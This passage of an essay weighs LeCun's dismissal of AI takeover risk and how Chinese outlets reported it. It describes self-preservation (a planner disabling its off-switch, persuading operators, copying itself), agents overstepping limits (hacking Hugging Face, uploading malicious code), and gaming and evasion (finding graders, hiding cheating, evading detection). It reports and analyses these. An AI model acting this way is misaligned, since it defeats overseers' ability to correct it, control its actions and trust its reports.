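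Bengio replied in 2023 that a system may seek self-preservation and power even without such a drive, because they help with virtually any other goal. Hinton made much the same argument in Shanghai in 2025.

LeCun's own objective-driven design, which searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, can illustrate the problem. Suppose an unfinished task has a cost of 1 and a finished task has a cost of 0, and the system predicts a 5% chance that its operator will switch it off halfway. A plan that leaves the switch alone has an expected cost of 0.05. A plan that first disables the switch adds 0.01 for the extra effort but removes the risk of shutdown, so the search selects it for its lower expected cost. A designer can prevent this with a guardrail that heavily penalizes touching the switch, but must also anticipate other routes, such as talking the operator out of using the switch or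 copying the program to another computer.

LeCun told Ng it was very improbable that people clever enough to build superintelligent systems would fail to give them good objectives. In Geneva he called his architecture "safe by construction" because the system can only pursue its objective within its guardrails, but he acknowledged that choosing the right objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem". Bengio compares the difficulty to writing a contract, where a capable party can follow the letter and violate the intention. The guardrails also block only the harms that the world model predicts, and anyone who runs an open system can delete them from the code.

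LeCun expects to have time to get the design right. In Geneva he said human-level AI would come through progressive innovations, beginning with something at the level of a rat or a cat. In Seoul he again ruled out the sudden appearance of an AI that dominates humanity, and called an AI takeover of the world science fiction, according to 박. Gradual progress helps, but abilities have not arrived in the order he described. Models already prove theorems and break into computers, while robots struggle with household chores. A developer who waits for cat-level machines before worrying about safety would get no warning before models gained dangerous hacking skills.

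His favourite comparison is with aircraft. In Geneva he said that an AI system is about as likely to seriously harm people as one's next jetliner is to blow up, because engineers will refine AI as they refined jet engines. Thompson objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs testing and government approval, and that chatbots are exempt only because their risk is tiny.

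LeCun's comparison fairly describes how engineers make a technology safe. But jetliners reached their low accident rate after many crashes, and after each one investigators could find the cause and regulators could ground the fleet. After an AI takeover, nobody could correct the design. The comparison therefore works only if smaller failures come first and developers act on them.

### The agent incidents of 2026

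Failures smaller than a takeover have occurred. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents being evaluated got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe this and other cases in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Some agents communicated through an old wiki site despite restrictions, and others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

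In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun told Forlini (2026) that he has "zero concerns" about these incidents. In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and the fault lay with "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. He also blamed poor decisions at AI companies on "paranoia" among followers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement concerned with AI risk, though this criticism has no bearing on whether their worries are justified.

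In Seoul he gave a similar explanation for recent AI-related attacks on South Korean financial firms. He said the companies deploying agents lacked security expertise and their sandboxes had security flaws. According to 金融界, he conceded that users can persuade an LLM to break its safety rules, and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain it completely. 박 quotes him at the same event as saying that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. These statements can both be true if fine-tuning makes such answers rarer but doesn't eliminate them. His long-term solution is objective-driven AI that checks safety constraints before it acts, which he called difficult but feasible to engineer. No such system yet does the work of today's agents, so companies have to rely on containment for now.

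Bengio drew the opposite lesson from the incidents. On 23 September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that the agents had acted against instructions, tried to evade detection and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He and LeCun disagree about whether the agents obeyed, partly because they use the word differently. OpenAI wanted its agents to do well on a test but also set limits, and the agents broke those limits to pursue the score. This required no wish to dominate, which weakens LeCun's argument from motivation. But searching for a marking scheme is very different from seeking control over people, and a secure sandbox would have prevented it.

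That same month Bengio named three conditions for serious harm: a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it and an environment that allows the system to act. LeCun's fix removes the third. Bengio agrees that security and monitoring are necessary. But according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he considers it almost certain that if capabilities keep growing and alignment remains unsolved, some systems will get through the defences, perhaps by persuading a person to help. The incidents cannot settle whether he is right, but they show that a well-funded laboratory can fail at the engineering LeCun relies on.

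Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, then applied the engineering comparison to such agents in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026). He argued that companies should withdraw them until they can fix them, as they would a car with defective brakes. LeCun took a fairly similar position in April 2023, when he told Ng that developers should stop deploying a product if a small trial reveals real harm. A company can withdraw agents that run on its own servers, but it can't withdraw weights it has already released, so it has to find any defects before release.

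## How Chinese media presented his views

This section draws on full reports of WAIC 2023 from seven Chinese outlets, a few already known and the rest found by searching in Chinese and English. Five of the seven mention LeCun. These reports are a tiny share of the coverage and include no television or social media, so they show how particular outlets treated him but not what most Chinese readers saw.

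### Seven reports from July 2023

Two newspapers gave fuller accounts of what LeCun said in Shanghai than the sentence in 环球网 about open source. They reported that he also spoke about LLMs and about keeping AI under control. Neither mentions Yu Kai, but the remarks almost certainly come from the dialogue, since it is LeCun's only known appearance at the conference.

The longer of the two accounts is by Li (2023), in *WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai, spotlighting homegrown AIGC*, a bilingual article for the 21st Century Business Herald. LeCun said that he disliked the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), because every intelligence is specialised, including the human kind. He also said that LLMs learn from text and not from video, so they do not understand the physical world and cannot plan. On governance, Li reports four claims:

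- Guardrails and controllable methods can keep AI from deceiving or dominating people.
- Strict regulation of AI development does not guarantee safety.
- In the long run, it takes open source to keep AI safe and benign.
- Everyone will one day deal with the digital world through an AI assistant, and a few people must not control AI.

These are, in outline, the arguments he later made at length in Hong Kong and Geneva.

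Wenhui Daily, a Shanghai newspaper, printed a different selection of his views on 7 July 2023. In its account, LeCun wanted developers to give AI fixed goals and a built-in nature, so that it had to be honest, obey and not harm people. A violation should trigger something like fear or pain. Since this is hard to build, he suggested starting with a system about as intelligent as a rat, putting it in a sandbox and working out how to train it into a good rat. Developers could then work up gradually to human intelligence. "Fear or pain" is probably an everyday description of the cost function in his objective-driven design, because in Beijing a month earlier he had compared cost to an agent's level of discomfort. The newspaper printed nothing from him on open source. Another page of the same issue reported David Patterson's case for RISC-V, a chip design that anyone may use free of charge, so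 the newspaper was not avoiding the subject.

The remaining reports have much less on LeCun. China Daily has two sentences about him and Yicai Global has one photo caption. Jiemian's English report does not mention him, and neither does International Financial News, which gave a full page to the companies exhibiting language models and chips.

| Outlet | LeCun on open source | LeCun on controlling AI | Space for LeCun | Space for Musk |
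|---|---|---|---|---|
| 环球网 | The only way to safe AI platforms | "Innovative" answers to ethical demands, no details | 1 sentence | 4 sentences |
| China Daily | Important for safety | Topic named, no details | 2 sentences | 1 sentence |
| Yicai Global | Nothing | "Future standards" | 1 caption | Opening sentence and 1 caption |
| Li | Needed for safety in the long run | Guardrails against deception and domination | 6 sentences in Chinese, none in English | 3 sentences in each language |
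| Wenhui Daily | Nothing | Fixed goals, guardrails, a "good rat" first | 5 sentences | A separate article |
| Jiemian | Nothing | Nothing | None | 3 sentences |
| International Financial News | Nothing | Nothing | None | None |

环球网 has "the only way" where China Daily has "the importance of open-source platforms", but the two reports are probably not independent accounts. China Daily's regional site took its article from a Shanghai talent-recruitment website nearly two weeks after the event. The article covers the opening ceremony in almost the same order as 环球网, from Musk, LeCun and Yao to the prizes and the younger researchers, so both texts may come from one handout. *World Artificial Intelligence Conference Kicks Off with Five Highlights* (2023), a press release on the conference, went out on GlobeNewswire on 7 July, but there is no evidence that LeCun's sentence came from it. If there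 was a common source, someone softened "only" and dropped the word for "beneficial" when putting it into English.

Li's wording is more useful as a check because it differs from both and includes details that neither has. The Chinese phrase is 开源才能, in which 才 means that only open source will do. Li's wording therefore supports the stronger version, but with the qualification "in the long run", which 环球网 lacks.

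No outlet quotes LeCun on human extinction or reports his view that an AI takeover is very unlikely. Li's remark about domination comes closest. Wenhui Daily printed doubts about such fears from David Holz, the founder of the image generator Midjourney, and Tang Xiao'ou, under a subheading to the effect that too much worry may be unnecessary. Holz said that people who think too much may miss many opportunities. Tang said he listened to comic dialogues before bed and did not believe a machine could surpass such interesting souls. LeCun is far better known for this kind of scepticism than either of them, but the article mentions him a few paragraphs earlier, among those proposing safeguards.

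Wenhui Daily also cited LeCun in support of an argument he was not making. It divided the industry into people who see ChatGPT as the start of general AI and people who want models adapted to particular industries, and named LeCun as the firmest member of the second camp. Immediately afterward, it described Tencent's and Baidu's plans to sell such models. But LeCun was talking about intelligence in general. His reason, as Li reports it, was that a system trained on text does not understand the physical world, and that applies just as much to a language model adapted for banks.

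Wenhui Daily's article on Musk includes his warning that a "superintelligence" more capable than people carries risks and needs regulation. Li omits the warning and leads with Musk's praise for China. Li's readers therefore learned that LeCun doubted strict regulation but not that Musk wanted regulation, while Wenhui Daily's readers learned of Musk's view but not LeCun's doubts. The two newspapers' selections favour opposite sides of the argument about AI risk, which complicates any charge of bias.

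### Errors on the way to the reader

Even the fullest account has to be read with care. Li reports Musk as predicting that the share of *artificial* intelligence will keep shrinking, straight after a clause about machines pulling further ahead. Wenhui Daily reports that the *human* share will shrink, which is evidently what he meant. The two words differ by one character in Chinese (人工 and 人类). A similar slip in LeCun's six sentences would be harder to spot, because most of them appear in only one report. Jiemian makes a more obvious mistake when it describes the conference as returning from five years online, then counts 600,000 visitors who attended those five editions in person.

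Bit Wise (2024) observed in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that several Chinese outlets quickly translate and analyse any interview with a prominent figure, such as Sam Altman, Bengio or Stuart Russell. Bengio and Russell are known for their warnings about AI. This speed has a drawback, as the coverage of LeCun's Beijing lecture in June 2023 shows.

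品玩 published the lecture on the day he gave it, beginning with a Chinese summary that it credited to ChatGPT. The summary is accurate but draws only on the first few minutes of the talk, perhaps because the software could not process the rest of such a long text. It includes his complaint that current systems do not reason or plan, and the success of self-supervised learning, but omits the architecture he went on to propose and the hard-wired cost functions that he believed would keep such a system safe.

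The English transcript underneath is a much better source, and 品玩 deserves credit for printing it and noting that it was a rough draft. But some caption errors are real words with the wrong meaning. LeCun appears to say that language models can "elucidate or confabulate stories", where he must have said "hallucinate". Anyone translating the draft into Chinese could make his criticism read as praise.

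AsianFin, the English service of the technology outlet TMTPost, made a similar mistake in its 2024 interview about the bomb comparison. It quotes LeCun as saying that AI systems "are much smarter than the actual situation". He was arguing that AI is not very dangerous, so he probably said that people think the systems are smarter than they are. The article also wrongly calls him a former chief scientist of Google. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, introduced himself to the US Senate's intelligence committee by his posts at NYU and Meta. AsianFin may have confused him with Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023.

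These errors don't consistently help or hurt LeCun's case. They probably come from haste and repeated translation. Similar errors appeared in coverage of Hinton, such as Yicai dating his Turing Award to 2019 instead of 2018.

### Coverage of speakers who disagree with him

Yicai, which had given LeCun a caption, gave Hinton a full article and an exclusive interview when he delivered a keynote on 26 July 2025. Jin and Qian reported his argument that people could not simply switch off AI agents more intelligent than themselves, because the agents would talk them out of it. He compared people in that position to three-year-olds dealing with adults. He also compared the present situation to raising a tiger cub, which the owner must either train not to attack or get rid of, and he thought that getting rid of AI was impossible. The reporters added that in a speech the previous December he had put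 the chance of human extinction from AI within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent.

Two other articles from the same conference reported similar concerns. Andrew Yao called for stronger safety governance in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025), arguing that AI, unlike traditional algorithms, comes with no theoretical guarantees. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked developers to put safety ahead of the race for bigger black boxes in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First* (Jin, 2025). The Shanghai Municipal Government also praised Hinton's conversation with Zhou Bowen as "thought-provoking" on its website.

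Yicai's coverage of the two men is not enough to show that it prefers pessimists. Hinton had recently won a Nobel Prize, and he gave a keynote and spoke to Yicai's reporters at the conference, whereas LeCun spoke by video link during a crowded morning. AI agents had also become much more capable in the two years between the speeches. Hinton's message may also have suited the hosts. He told Yicai that no country wants AI to take over, so any country that learned how to prevent it would gladly share the method. On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization.

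Yicai's article on Hinton contains no reply from LeCun or any other sceptic, and Li's 2023 article contains no reply to LeCun. Headlines also tended to emphasise a speaker's standing. Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), on that year's BAAI Conference, called all three "luminaries", though their views of the danger differ greatly. Yicai called Hinton an "AI godfather", and IT之家 gave LeCun the same title in 2026. These labels are even-handed, but they don't show readers that the men disagree. AsianFin made the disagreement clearer by setting out Hinton's view of the risks next to LeCun's.

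Bengio makes a weaker comparison, since his name on the 2026 guest list reveals nothing about how reporters handled his warnings.

### Official positions

LeCun's conclusion about openness is close to Chinese policy. Xi Jinping spoke in person at WAIC for the first time on 17 July 2026. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China noted in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, that Xi had reaffirmed the commitment to open-source AI in the speech, despite speculation that rising costs and risks would end it. The Fudan University scholar Jiang Tianjiao (2026) likewise called in Beijing Review for open source code and more sharing of technology, so that AI does not become a tool of competition and monopoly for a few countries.

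China Daily highlighted the same theme in 2025. *In the AI age, what will shape the future*, its report on a conversation between Harry Shum and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, opens with the "new vitality" that open-source models have brought to AI.

Beijing and LeCun support open models for different reasons. In Schaefer's analysis, popular open models give Beijing a chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. LeCun wants openness to prevent dependence on either Chinese or American companies. Both he and Xi speak of protecting cultural diversity, but Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model on its own data to rely less on China's. Chinese officials also don't appear to share LeCun's doubts about regulation, since Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules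 on what Chinese companies may publish.

Official Chinese language on the risk of losing control of AI has moved away from LeCun's position. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified Xi's WAIC speech as his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She cautioned that it was unclear whether China's leaders meant the same thing by the term as safety researchers do. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group attributed the change to China's progress in AI, saying that officials could treat such dangers as remote while Chinese models lagged. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong (2026) connected Xi's speech with 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in British security tests, none of which caused known harm.

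In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These views are much closer to Hinton's and Bengio's than to LeCun's.

China's official position thus matches LeCun's on open models but increasingly differs from his on the danger of AI. Outlets that simply followed the official position would quote him on open models and avoid his views on danger. The 环球网 report of 2023 fits that pattern, but it appeared three years before Xi's speech. Wenhui Daily did the opposite in the same week. Both outlets belong to Party-controlled media groups, as does China Daily. Such ownership makes official guidance possible, but there is no evidence of any in the coverage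 of LeCun, and the differences between the reports make a common instruction less likely.

The coverage of his Seoul talk on 12 October 2026 supports the same conclusion. IT之家 reported only his case for world models. Less than two hours later, 金融界 ran a headline with his view that engineering can control the risk of AI escaping human control. This was less than three months after Xi's warning. The article added that others judge the danger differently.
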